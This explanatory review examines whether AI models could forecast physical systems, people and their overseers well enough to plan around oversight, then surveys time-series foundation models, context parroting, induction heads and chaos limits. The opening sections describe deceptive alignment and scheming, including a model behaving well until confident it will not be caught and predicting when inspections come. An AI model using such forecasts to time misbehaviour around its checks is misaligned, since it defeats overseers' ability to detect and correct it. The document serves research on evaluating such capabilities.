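# Can AI models forecast physical and social trajectories well enough to plan around overseers?

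## What a model would have to predict to plan around an overseer

An AI model's overseer consists of the people and automated systems that check what the model does and can correct or stop it. At an AI company, these might be a program that scans every command the model runs, an engineer who reads a sample of the logs, and a team that decides whether to retrain or withdraw the model. A model that planned around its overseer would act differently depending on how likely a check was. To do so, it would have to forecast what will happen in its surroundings, what people will do, and when and how it will be checked. Physicists, roboticists and economists have each studied parts of this ability, mostly for reasons unrelated to oversight.

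### Where the question comes from

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until its outputs score well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) considers a model that training leaves with its own objective, which fits the training score well enough but also covers what happens after training ends. Such a model has a reason to avoid modification, because a modified version might stop pursuing the objective. It would therefore behave as its developers wish as long as they can change it. The paper calls this deceptive alignment and illustrates it with a toy agent that can go to corner A, as the developers intend, or to corner B, its own objective. If the agent goes to B during the first two episodes, which are the training period, training modifies it to go to A from then on. The modifications stop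 after the second episode, so an agent whose objective covers many later episodes does best by going to A twice and then switching to B. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) restates the argument and adds that any flexible training by gradient descent, including next-word prediction, could produce a model with its own objective.

Even the toy agent has to predict that visiting B leads to a modification and that the modifications end after the second episode. It also has to tell which episode it is in. An agent that expected the modifications to go on forever would keep going to A, as the developers wanted.

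In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) defines a "schemer" as a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. He gives three prerequisites for scheming: situational awareness, goals that extend beyond the current training episode, and a belief that scoring well now will serve those goals. Situational awareness covers general knowledge of the world, including how machine learning works, and "self-locating" knowledge, such as which model this is and who is training it. Carlsmith notes that a schemer might not need much self-locating knowledge to get started, since it could decide to perform well whatever its circumstances.

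The hard part for a schemer is choosing when to stop behaving well, since behaving well all the time takes almost no forecasting. Carlsmith suggests that schemers might hold back until they are "extremely confident they won't get caught". He thinks that confidence may be difficult to reach while humans are setting traps.

Whether any model would have this motive is a separate and disputed question. Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that a goal-directed, situationally aware, somewhat better than human model trained by the standard methods of the time would have such a motive. He argued that scheming might not arise because it may be a poor way to gain power and because the extra reasoning it takes may worsen a model's performance in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes wide disagreement among experts about whether AI systems could come to operate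 outside anyone's control. It lists three requirements for this: the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use it, and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for assessing propensities as well as capabilities.

Predictive ability is a capability, and researchers can test it without settling whether a model has a motive to scheme. In *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming*, Carlsmith calls situational awareness "a capability like any other" and says it shows up in a model's answers, predictions and actions. He acknowledges that a model with a motive to scheme might score low on purpose. He is less worried about this when testers know which answer would have demonstrated the ability, because training can then reward that answer. Forecasting suits this approach because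 testers eventually learn whether the event happened.

### From observation to result

An agent that plans from a forecast observes something, forecasts what will follow, chooses an action, and gets a result. For example, a delivery robot in an office corridor detects a woman walking towards a doorway, forecasts that she will reach it in three seconds, and waits. She then stops to answer her phone, so the wait was unnecessary. For a model planning around an overseer, the observation would be whatever evidence it receives about checks, and the result might be a retraining run. The plan can fail at any step, and even a perfect forecast is useless if the model lacks the permissions to act on it.

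In the second step, the agent also has to predict what would happen under each action open to it, which forecasters call a conditional forecast. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes this as knowledge of how an agent's actions influence future outcomes. It also points out that an internal model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. An AI model planning around an overseer could therefore know almost nothing about the company that runs it, as long as it had an accurate picture of the overseer's checks.

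Could an agent skip the forecast and get by on well-trained habits? Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that for a broad class of agents the answer is no. They describe the environment by its transition probabilities: $P$ is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They then suppose that an agent can pursue goals made of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, and that its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can query such an agent can work out the transition probabilities from its choices alone. The method is to offer it either-or goals. Which alternative it goes for reveals which one is more likely to succeed, and enough of these choices pin down the underlying probability to within

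$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

of the truth. So the agent's behaviour already contains a predictive model, whether or not anyone built one into it, and longer goals require a more accurate one. For an agent that aims only at the very next state, the same authors proved that nothing of the sort follows.

The guarantee is weak for rare transitions. If an agent reaches 90% of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 51 sub-goals, the error bound is about 0.11 for a transition with probability 0.5 and about 0.02 for one with probability 0.01. The second bound is twice the probability itself, so the agent may treat a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible and still be as competent as the theorem assumes. Richens and colleagues conclude more generally that agents need not learn rare transitions, which could easily include a surprise inspection.

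The proof also assumes that the agent observes its whole environment and that the environment's probabilities never change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the first assumption. The second does not hold if an overseer revises the checks from month to month.

### Five things to predict

The forecasts that such a plan might call on fall into five groups, which differ a great deal in difficulty:

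- Physical processes, for example how long a chemical reaction in an automated laboratory will take to finish.
- Moving agents, such as where the people and vehicles in a warehouse will be a few seconds from now.
- Human choices. Will an engineer approve a proposed change to a program, or ask questions about it first? The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the ability to predict people's beliefs and motives, under the name "theory of mind", among the capabilities relevant to loss of control.
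- World events, such as whether a legislature will pass a bill before the end of the year.
- The overseer: whether a check will come, when, and what it will examine.

The overseer is partly a mixture of the other four. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, overseers draw evidence from a model's internal activations (the values it computes as it runs), its chain of thought (the text it writes while working on a task), its actions in the outside world, and its communication with other AI systems. An automated filter on actions may behave as regularly as a machine. But a person decides whether to take the filter's alert seriously, and whether the company tightens its rules next month may depend on events in the news. A model could be good at forecasting the filter and very bad at forecasting that person's decision or the company's rules.

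### Targets that react to the forecaster

Predictions can change many social outcomes, though they don't change the weather. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this distinction to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast changes the economy it describes and so invalidates itself. Their examples come from digital platforms. A service that predicts light traffic on a road sends drivers there and makes the prediction false, while a site that displays a video prominently because it predicts a visitor will like it makes the prediction more likely to come true.

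Morgenstern was too pessimistic, at least in principle. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a published forecast can still be correct if the outcome depends on it continuously (without sudden jumps). Suppose that when a service announces that a fraction $x$ of drivers will take the main road, the fraction that actually does so is $0.8 - 0.6x$. A forecast of 20% would be wrong, because 68% would then take the road, but a forecast of 50% would be correct. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

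Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions, which can alter events, from private ones, which cannot. A model's forecast of an inspection is private while it stays inside the model but becomes public if the model writes it in a chain of thought that somebody reads. The model's resulting action is harder to keep private. An overseer who notices odd behaviour on unchecked tasks may start checking them, which would make the old forecast wrong. An overseer may also anticipate the forecasting and inspect when a model would expect no inspection. That response changes abruptly rather than smoothly, so the 1950s result gives no guarantee for it. Game theory studies repeated contests with such an opponent.

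Research on self-driving cars distinguishes open-loop from closed-loop tests, according to whether the model's actions affect what happens next. In an open-loop test, the model receives fixed, recorded scenarios and its actions do not affect future states, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. In a closed-loop test, the model actually drives, usually in a simulator. Each action changes the next observation, and errors accumulate, as *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) notes. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a benchmark that replays the other cars' recorded paths regardless of what the tested car does with one in which the other cars respond. If the tested car brakes too late, the car beside it carries on as recorded in the replay. In the responsive simulation,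 that car might swerve, and the model would then face a scene that its own mistake created. Similarly, forecasting last year's inspections from a log would be an open-loop task, but a model that acts on such forecasts is in a closed loop.

### How a language model makes a forecast, and how to score it

Current language models are transformers, neural networks that take a sequence of items and give a probability for each possible next item. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, a well-trained transformer puts most of its probability on 10. Repeatedly adding the predicted item to the sequence and running the network again extends the series to any length. The context is the starting sequence given to the model at the time of use, as distinct from information stored in its parameters during training. If a user pastes in a week of hourly temperatures, those 168 numbers are the context.

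Zhang and Gilpin (2024), in *Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems*, use Singapore's weather to distinguish two ways of forecasting. The classical way is to train a model on Singapore's past weather. In zero-shot forecasting, the model has never trained on that system and relies only on its context. A model's forecasts of its own overseer would presumably be close to zero-shot, since its training data would seldom include a record of the checks it is about to face.

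Chaotic systems limit how far ahead any forecaster can predict. Small errors in these systems grow exponentially, and the Lyapunov time is the time an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. A forecast that starts with an error of 0.001 has an error of 0.0027 after one Lyapunov time and about 1.1 after seven. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only 2.3 Lyapunov times. The Lyapunov time is about five minutes for some oscillating chemical reactions, 36 days for the tumbling of Saturn's moon Hyperion and some five million years for the Solar System.

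The usual measure of probability forecasts for yes-or-no events is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of rain scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if it rains and $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ if it stays dry. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. A forecaster whose 70% forecasts come true seven times in ten averages 0.21 on them.

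A forecaster can have a low average error and still miss the cases that matter. If one task in a hundred is inspected, a forecaster that always puts the chance of inspection at zero misses every inspection, yet its average Brier score is a nearly perfect 0.01. *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021) describes the same problem in how forecasts for self-driving cars are scored. It compares two forecasts of another vehicle's path in a simulated head-on encounter, one with the vehicle steering away and one with it veering into the car's path. The two had identical average errors, but the car's plan was about four times as sensitive to the second (0.90 against 0.21 on the paper's measure). The paper proposes weighting each error by its influence on the plan. Applying the same weighting to forecasts of an overseer would give most of the weight to the few occasions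 when a different forecast would have changed the model's actions.

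## How a transformer continues a series of numbers from its context

A transformer selects each next item from a fixed list of tokens, which for a language model are mostly words and pieces of words. Temperatures and voltages can take any value in a range, so they have to be converted into a form the network can process before it can forecast them.

### From measurements to tokens and back

Chronos, which Amazon researchers released in 2024, is a time-series foundation model, meaning a large model pretrained on many numerical series so that it can forecast new ones without retraining. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025) describes how Chronos turns values into tokens. The model divides each value in the context by the mean absolute value of the context, $s$, assigns the result to one of $B$ numbered bins, and uses the bin number as the token. By default, the bins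 cover values from about $-15s$ to $15s$, so the centres of neighbouring bins are $30s/(B-1)$ apart.

Suppose there are 3,001 bins and the context is 10, 20, 30, 20. Then $s$ is 20 and the bin centres are 0.2 apart, so rounding changes the values very little. But if a series stays within two units of 1,000, the bins are 10 units wide, so all of its values land in the same bin and Chronos receives a flat line.

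The process then works as it does for text, with bins in place of words. The software draws a bin at random according to the network's probabilities and uses the bin's central value as the next point of the forecast. It then adds the new token to the context and repeats the step. A hundred runs give a hundred possible futures, and their spread shows how uncertain the forecast is. Training uses the cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the model's probability for the correct bin shrinks. *Chronos* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, calls this "regression via classification". The method doesn't impose a shape on the probabilities, so a forecast can have two separate peaks, for example when a machine is about to either speed up or stop.

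Many other foundation models, including TimesFM, Moirai and Amazon's later Chronos-Bolt, group consecutive values into patches and turn each patch into a single input. This can lose fine detail. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) gave Chronos-Bolt a signal combining a slow and a fast oscillation. The model largely missed the fast oscillation when each patch held 16 values, and a version with one value per patch did better.

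A general-purpose language model can also read numbers as digits. In *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) rescaled each series to lie between 1.50 and 8.50, wrote each value with three digits, and separated the values with commas. The first digit divides the range into ten coarse bins, the second divides each of those into ten finer ones, and so on, so the model's probabilities for the digits give a probability for each bin.

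### Forecasting by copying

What does the network do with the context once it has it? In their work on zero-shot forecasting, Zhang and Gilpin had noticed that Chronos often looked as if it was copying: its forecast of a chaotic series repeated an earlier part of that series. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, turned this into an algorithm that uses no neural network at all. Given a context of $L$ values $x_1, \dots, x_L$ and a chosen length $D$, it works as follows:

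1. Take the last $D$ values of the context.
2. Measure the distance between them and every earlier stretch of $D$ values that ends at position $L-D$ or before. The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences.
3. Find the closest stretch. If it ends at position $s$, copy everything that followed it, $x_{s+1}, \dots, x_L$, as the forecast.
4. If the forecast needs to be longer, repeat the copied block.

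In the series 2, 5, 9, 4, 1, 3, 7, 8, 2, 6 with $D = 2$, the last two values are 2, 6. The closest earlier pair is 2, 5, at a distance of 1, and the next closest is 3, 7, at a distance of about 1.4. Copying what followed 2, 5 gives the forecast 9, 4, 1, 3, 7, 8, 2, 6, which then repeats. If the last value had been 6.5 instead of 6, the closest pair would have been 3, 7, and the forecast would have been 8, 2, 6.5, repeating. A small change in one measurement can therefore make the algorithm copy from a different part of the series.

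Zhang and Gilpin tested copying against the leading foundation models of 2025 on 135 simulated chaotic systems from fields such as neuroscience, climate science and astrophysics. Each forecaster received 512 points of one variable, about 17 Lyapunov times, and predicted the next 300 points, or 10 Lyapunov times. They repeated this for every variable and for 20 random starting points per system. Copying had the lowest error and came closest to reproducing each system's attractor, the set of states that the system settles into over the long run. It needed about a millionth of the computation that Chronos did.

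Copying's lead over the models was large on clean data and much smaller on noisy data. With 0.1% noise, copying stayed close to the true series for 2.2 Lyapunov times on average, compared with 1.7 for Chronos and between 0.8 and 1.1 for TimesFM, Time-MoE and Chronos-Bolt. With 10% noise, the average was 1.0 for copying and 0.9 for both Chronos and TimesFM, a difference within the margin of error. Copying also did well on heart recordings and measurements from electronic circuits, but Moirai and Time-MoE had slightly lower errors than copying on a simulated turbulent flow.

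Most of the foundation models failed in the same way, with forecasts of an oscillating series that flattened out and drifted towards its mean. Yu and colleagues trace this to the training loss, and illustrate it with three models forecasting a series that jumps at random between 0 and 1. A model trained to minimise squared error, such as TimesFM, does best by forecasting the average, about 0.5. A model trained on absolute error, such as Chronos-Bolt, forecasts the median. Chronos, which is trained with cross-entropy loss, forecasts either 0 or 1. A forecast of 0.5 at least makes sense as the probability of a yes-or-no event, but if a vehicle will pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, forecasting its average position places it at the obstacle.

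Newer models still have this problem. *Noise Titration* (2026) found that many foundation models drifted to uninformative forecasts on chaotic series, although Chronos-2 was generally the strongest of them. A model trained specifically for the task had errors ten to a hundred times smaller. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) found that Chronos-2's forecasts of a simulated food chain had limited accuracy in the short term and failed in the long term.

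But chaotic series are an unusually hard test. The gap in *Noise Titration* narrowed considerably on non-chaotic series. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that on GIFT-Eval, a general forecasting benchmark, each of three zero-shot foundation models beat every statistical and neural baseline listed. Even in Zhang and Gilpin's tests, Chronos beat copying when the context was short. They suggest that Chronos then continues the local trend, which a copying algorithm cannot do.

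### What copying cannot do

A copied forecast always ends in a loop, and a chaotic system never exactly repeats itself. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, proved that pure copying cannot produce chaos, and then showed how little has to change before it can. Let $z_t$ be the current state, $c_\tau$ the most similar state in the context, and $c_{\tau+1}$ the state that followed it. Their rule is

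$$z_{t+1} = c_{\tau+1} + \alpha\,(z_t - c_\tau).$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is context parroting. With any other value, the forecast adds $\alpha$ times the difference between the present and its closest match, and the search for a match is repeated at every step. In the example above, the present pair is 2, 6 and its closest match is 2, 5, so the second values differ by 1. The next value is therefore 9 if $\alpha = 0$, 10 if $\alpha = 1$ and 10.01 if $\alpha = 1.01$. When $\alpha$ is above 1, small differences grow from step to step, as they do in a chaotic system.

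Hemmer and colleagues fitted the rule to 54 chaotic systems. When they minimised the error of the next step, $\alpha$ was mostly below 1, and the forecasts settled into fixed points or cycles. When they fitted it to reproduce the attractor, $\alpha$ was typically about 1.01. They also used each fit to estimate the rate at which errors grow, which measures how chaotic a system is. These estimates had a correlation of about 0.90 with the true rates in the second fit, but only 0.18 in the first. Training for the next step, which is how developers usually train forecasting models, can therefore push even a very simple forecaster towards parroting.

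Zhang and Gilpin accept that copying produces loops, but argue that this matters less as the context gets longer, because the loops also get longer and their statistics approach those of the real system. Their long-range test gives mixed support for this argument. Over more than 300 Lyapunov times, copying was best at ranking systems by the fractal dimension of their attractors, but DynaMix, a model pretrained on chaotic systems, was better at ranking them by how fast errors grow.

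A model forecasting its overseer could predict an automated scan that runs every sixth hour by copying alone. Copying would not help it predict an inspection whose timing somebody draws at random, because the closest match in the past has no bearing on the next draw.

### Induction heads

Language models contain circuits that copy in much the same way. A transformer's attention heads bring information from earlier positions in the sequence to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes pairs of heads that complete patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the context and A appears again, they raise the probability of B. For example, after a text that contains "The cat sat on the mat", the words "The cat" make "sat on the mat" more likely.

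*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the circuit needs two layers because B and the second A share no information at first. A head in the first layer records at B's position that A came just before it. A head in the second layer, working from the second A, can then find that record and copy B. The rule does not depend on what A and B are, so they can be words or the bins that stand for 9.1 and 9.4 volts.

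The evidence that these heads matter is strongest for small models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes experiments in which removing the heads from a small, attention-only transformer damaged its ability to learn from the context. The heads also appear abruptly during training, just as that ability improves sharply. Larger models still have these heads, but the mechanism is more complicated. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 of them in ordinary language models with 1.7 billion parameters.

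Zhang and Gilpin point out that context parroting works like an induction head but matches several tokens rather than one, and they think several induction heads could plausibly combine to produce it. That would explain why language models trained only on text can forecast numerical series. The argument rests on similar behaviour, not on a circuit traced inside Chronos. Yu and colleagues add some evidence from the model's attention. Chronos sorts values into bins, which makes the network's representations of neighbouring values more distinct, and it concentrates its attention almost entirely on the most relevant part of the context. Chronos-Bolt, which does not use bins, spreads its attention more widely and parrots less well.

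### Evidence for more than copying

In *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context*, Bao, Lai and Gilpin (2026) looked for a more general strategy than copying, which depends on finding one good match in the context. They used transformers small enough to study closely, with two layers, one attention head per layer, a vocabulary of 100 bins and a context of 512 values. They trained each transformer on a single variable from one simulated system, then tested it on a different system without retraining. The transformers beat simple baselines such as forecasting the mean, but did worse the more the new system's statistics differed from the training system's.

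Their explanation has two parts, and the first is delay embedding, which uses past readings of one variable in place of variables that nobody measured. For example, one photograph of a swing at its lowest point does not show which way it is moving, but two taken a moment apart do. By Takens' theorem, if a deterministic system has an attractor of dimension $d$, then under mild conditions $2d+1$ successive readings of one variable are enough to recover the attractor's essential geometry. For the Lorenz system, a simplified three-variable model of atmospheric convection, Liu and colleagues note that at most seven readings of one variable are enough to determine the next. The length $D$ in context parroting plays the same role as this number of readings.

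Bao and colleagues tested transformers on a system whose number of variables they could set from 3 to 25. The transformers had been trained on other systems with three variables, and were given only one variable of this one. For each setting, the researchers worked out how many past values a simple statistical model needed to best match the transformer's predictions. This number, the transformer's effective memory, grew in proportion to the dimension of the system's attractor. A measure of how many independent patterns the transformer's attention used also rose with the dimension. Since a single variable does not directly show how many others there are, the transformer must have adjusted to the series in its context.

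The second part is the transfer operator, which describes how a whole spread of possible states moves forward in time. A table of transition frequencies approximates it. Suppose a log records a machine's state every minute and shows what followed 40 idle minutes. If the next minute was busy in 10 of those cases, the estimated chance of going from idle to busy is 25%. Doing the same for every pair of states fills the table, and applying the table repeatedly gives probabilities for two, three or more minutes ahead. The table uses all 40 idle minutes, whereas parroting copies what followed the one whose recent history looked most like the present.

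Bao and colleagues reconstructed the table implied by each transformer's predictions and compared it with one computed from all the variables of the true system. The two agreed on the main timescales, and on the regions in which the system lingers before moving on. Counting also implies a particular rate of improvement. If a state has $M$ possible successors and appears $N$ times in the context, the expected error of its row in the table is about

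$$\frac{M-1}{2N},$$

where error means the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Because $N$ grows in proportion to the context length $L$, the error should fall as $1/L$. Across 500 transformers, each with its own pair of systems, the error in the predicted long-run distribution of states fell at roughly this rate.

The formula also gives a larger expected error for rarer states. A state with four possible successors that takes up 10% of a 500-point context appears 50 times, and its expected error is 0.03. If it takes up only 1%, it appears five times and the formula gives 0.3, though the approximation behind the formula is no longer reliable with so few appearances. A model that counts from its context would therefore learn very little about rare inspections.

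These results come from toy models, and Bao and colleagues inferred the strategy mainly from the transformers' predictions. Earlier theoretical work shows that a two-layer transformer can implement pair counting, which makes the explanation plausible for their models but does not establish it for a model the size of Chronos. When Bao and colleagues retrained their transformers with longer contexts, the next-step error on unseen systems soon stopped falling, although the $1/L$ rate might suggest further gains. They think this is because the strategy needs only the statistics of short sequences.

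### Why a longer history helps, and when it stops helping

The first report that forecasts improve with context in a regular way came from Liu and colleagues. They used LLaMA-2 with 13 billion parameters, a language model trained on text, and gave it series of about a thousand steps with no instructions. Some came from chaotic equations, some from random processes with fixed rules. Because they had generated the series themselves, they could compare the model's probabilities for the next value with the true ones. For most systems, the error fell as a power of the number of steps observed:

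$$\text{error} \propto L^{-\alpha}.$$

This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in the copying rule. A formula like this is called a scaling law, and this one is an in-context scaling law because the model's parameters never change. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, halving the error takes four times as much context.

In a chaotic equation with added noise, the model learned both the typical next value and how the uncertainty of that value depended on the current one. As the context grew, its error fell about as fast as that of a small neural network that Liu and colleagues trained from scratch at every context length, and ended up lower. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this, since they drew many of the rules at random. But in more complex systems, with nine or more discrete states, the error hardly improved with context, even for a version of LLaMA-2 with 70 billion parameters.

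Liu and colleagues did not explain where the exponent comes from, but Zhang and Gilpin later derived one for context parroting. The forecast is as good as the closest match, and the match gets closer as the context covers the attractor more densely. Halving the typical gap between neighbouring points takes twice as many points if the attractor is a line and four times as many if it is a surface. In general the gap shrinks as $L^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the attractor's fractal dimension, which need not be a whole number. So $\alpha$ should equal $1/d$, and halving the error should take $2^d$ times as much context, which is four times for $d = 2$ and 64 times for $d = 6$. Across the chaotic systems they simulated, the measured exponents had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with this prediction.

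This result is about the copying algorithm. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that it may partly explain how language models behave, but they leave strongly random systems, which made up much of Liu and colleagues' evidence, to future work. The result is compatible with the $1/L$ rate that Bao and colleagues found, because the two concern different errors. Counting transitions between a fixed set of bins gets more accurate at the same rate in any dimension, but the error from rounding into bins remains. Finding ever closer matches removes the rounding error too, but requires a much longer context in high dimensions.

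The exceptions were two of Liu and colleagues' series, both forms of Brownian motion (a random walk), where the error stopped improving after about 100 steps. They attribute this to the lack of a stable long-run distribution, which means the walk keeps reaching values that the context has not covered. Real series often change their behaviour in other ways too, and they contain noise that no amount of history can remove. *Retrieval Mechanisms Surpass Long-Context Scaling in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) argues that in such settings a longer history does not reliably improve a forecast and can make it worse, because noise accumulates in the context. It favours retrieving only the relevant parts of the past.

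Even when the rules stay fixed, a long record can contain less information than its length suggests. Readings taken one second apart are nearly copies of each other. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, worked out the effect in another toy model, a simplified form of attention that learns a linear relation from examples. If the examples resemble their neighbours but the new case is unrelated to them, $L$ examples are worth only

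$$L_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1+\rho}{k+\rho}\,L$$

independent ones, where $\rho$ is the amount of noise and $k$ measures how strongly the examples are correlated ($k = 1$ if they are independent). With $\rho = 1$ and $k = 3$, a thousand examples are worth 500. When the new case is itself correlated with the examples, as the next point of a series usually is, the error falls, and it falls most with the softmax attention that standard transformers use.

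Changing rules are probably the more serious problem for forecasting an overseer. If a company revised its checks every month, a model with years of logs in its context would still have at most a month of records on the current checks.

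## How far ahead physical systems can be forecast

The laws of physics, unlike a company's checks on its AI models, don't change from month to month. Forecasts of a physical system can still become inaccurate quickly if the system is chaotic.

### The limit set by chaos

Suppose a forecaster knows the rules of a chaotic system perfectly but measures its present state with a small error $\delta_0$. On average the error grows exponentially, so after a time $t$ it is

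$$\delta(t) = \delta_0\, e^{t/T},$$

where $T$ is the Lyapunov time. The forecast stops being useful when this reaches the largest error the forecaster can tolerate, $\Delta$. Setting $\delta(t) = \Delta$ and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

$$t_h = T \ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}.$$

If the starting error is one thousandth and the tolerated error is 1, the forecast horizon is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ Lyapunov times. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely only doubles the horizon, to $\ln 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 13.8$ Lyapunov times. Doubling it again would take a further millionfold improvement.

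The formula also gives the starting precision a forecast needs. For Hyperion, a year is about ten Lyapunov times. To forecast the moon's tumbling a year ahead with an error of at most 0.1, an astronomer would have to start with an error of about 0.000004. For two years, the starting error would have to be about 25,000 times smaller.

The Lyapunov time is an average. Errors grow faster than average in some parts of an attractor and shrink in others, so some forecasts last longer than the formula suggests and some fail sooner. The formula also assumes perfect knowledge of the rules. A model that has learned the rules from data adds a small error at every step, and these errors grow too.

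For current zero-shot models, the second kind of error seems to be the tighter limit. With a measurement error of 0.1% and a tolerated error of, for example, 30%, the formula gives a limit of 5.7 Lyapunov times. At that noise level, the best zero-shot forecaster in Zhang and Gilpin's tests stayed close to the true series for 2.2 Lyapunov times. Models trained on the one system they forecast can do better. In *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, such models made reasonable forecasts over four to five Lyapunov times on simulated data. The comparison is rough because the tests used different systems and measures, but it suggests that zero-shot models could improve a good deal before reaching the limit set by chaos.

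### The path and the statistics

Chaos limits forecasts of a system's exact path much more than forecasts of its long-run statistics. The logistic map, a simple model of population growth, illustrates the difference. It takes a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and computes the next one as $r\,x(1-x)$, where $r$ is a fixed parameter. With $r = 4$ the map is chaotic, and errors double at each step on average. Two runs that start at 0.300000 and 0.300001 therefore bear no resemblance to each other after about 20 steps. But both runs spend a third of their time below 0.25, as do runs from almost any other starting value.

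A factory manager needs only the statistics of a chaotic process to know how many hours a month it will spend above its safe temperature. For a particular time, such as noon next Thursday, the statistics give only the probability that the process will be above that temperature.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, describes two cases in which even the statistics of a chaotic system cannot be predicted. The chaos can be non-stationary, so that the statistics drift unpredictably. It can also be multistable, so that the system has several possible long-run behaviours and its starting point determines which one it ends up in.

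### Models trained on chaotic systems

General-purpose forecasting models tend to do poorly on chaotic series, so several groups have trained models only on chaotic systems. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025), in *Panda*, wanted far more of these systems than scientists have published, so they made new ones from 129 published systems, such as the Lorenz equations and the double pendulum. They picked random pairs, slightly altered the parameters of both systems, and coupled them so that one drove the other. They then simulated each combined system and discarded it if it settled down, grew without bound or repeated itself. This produced about 20,000 new systems for training. For testing, they held out 20 of the original 129 and generated about 9,300 more systems from those 20.

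Panda is a transformer with 21 million parameters. It splits each variable's time series into patches of 16 values and alternates between attention across time and attention across variables. Chronos uses only attention across time and forecasts each variable separately, which loses information when the variables influence each other.

On the unseen systems, Panda's errors over the next 128 time steps were lower than those of Chronos, TimesFM, Time-MoE and DynaMix, and lower than those of a version of Chronos that Lai and colleagues had trained further on the same chaotic data. They set the length of a step by each system's main rhythm, so 128 steps covers a different number of Lyapunov times in different systems. Panda also beat the retrained Chronos on recordings of a real double pendulum, crawling worms and networks of 28 electronic oscillators. In the electronic networks, its lead grew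 as the coupling between the oscillators got stronger.

Lai and colleagues found that a model like this gains more from new systems than from more data on the same ones. They trained it on eight datasets with the same total number of points, ranging from a single run of each of 20,000 systems to 128 runs of each of 156 systems. The error on unseen systems fell steadily as the number of distinct systems rose. Their explanation is that more runs of a familiar system show in finer detail how often it visits each part of its attractor, but eventually add nothing new about the shapes that attractors can have.

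Panda's lead over the retrained Chronos on long-run statistics disappears as forecasts get longer. Over 512 steps, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and forecast distributions of states (lower is better) was 3.93 for Panda and 4.72 for Chronos. The two were level by 2,048 steps, and Chronos was slightly ahead at 3,584, with 6.05 against 6.39. These gaps are small compared with the variation between systems. The order reverses because Panda's forecasts eventually flatten towards the mean, while Chronos keeps copying from its context.

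In *ChaosNexus*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the same 20,000 systems but explicitly trained their model to match each system's statistics as well as its path. Their training loss penalises a forecast whose states have the wrong distribution, even if its errors at individual points are small. The model repeatedly merges neighbouring patches, so some layers process fast fluctuations and others slow trends. It also routes each input to a few specialised sub-networks, and its final layer receives a summary of the frequencies in the context.

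ChaosNexus was about as accurate as Panda over the first 128 steps and reproduced the attractors better. Its average error over those steps was still 68.9%, measured relative to the average size of the true and forecast values, so its forecasts of the path were often far off. Its advantage grew on more irregular systems. Liu, Zhao and colleagues increased the external forcing from 14 to 62 in Lorenz-96, a simplified model of the atmosphere. Panda's error on a measure of the system's energy rose to nearly 4.5, while ChaosNexus's stayed at about 2.5.

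DynaMix uses several recurrent networks instead of a transformer. A small network selects among them based on the context, and the selected networks generate the forecast by updating an internal state step by step. Lai and colleagues say this design captures long-run geometry better than transformers do, though its short-run forecasts in their tests were less accurate than Panda's.

### The weather

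Weather is the chaotic system that people forecast most often. Heninger and Johnson wrote in 2023 that after about ten days, large simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess based on the location's historical climate. Short-range forecasts had improved at an apparently linear rate. They guessed that this was because computing power had grown exponentially while the problem gets exponentially harder, which is what one would expect from the horizon formula.

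Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested ChaosNexus on hourly records from 5,672 weather stations around the world. The model received 512 hours of temperature, dew point, wind speed, wind direction and pressure, and forecast the next 120 hours. Although it had trained only on simulated chaotic systems, its average temperature error over the five days was below 1°C. Other neural networks had errors of at least 3°C after training on up to 473,000 samples of the station data.

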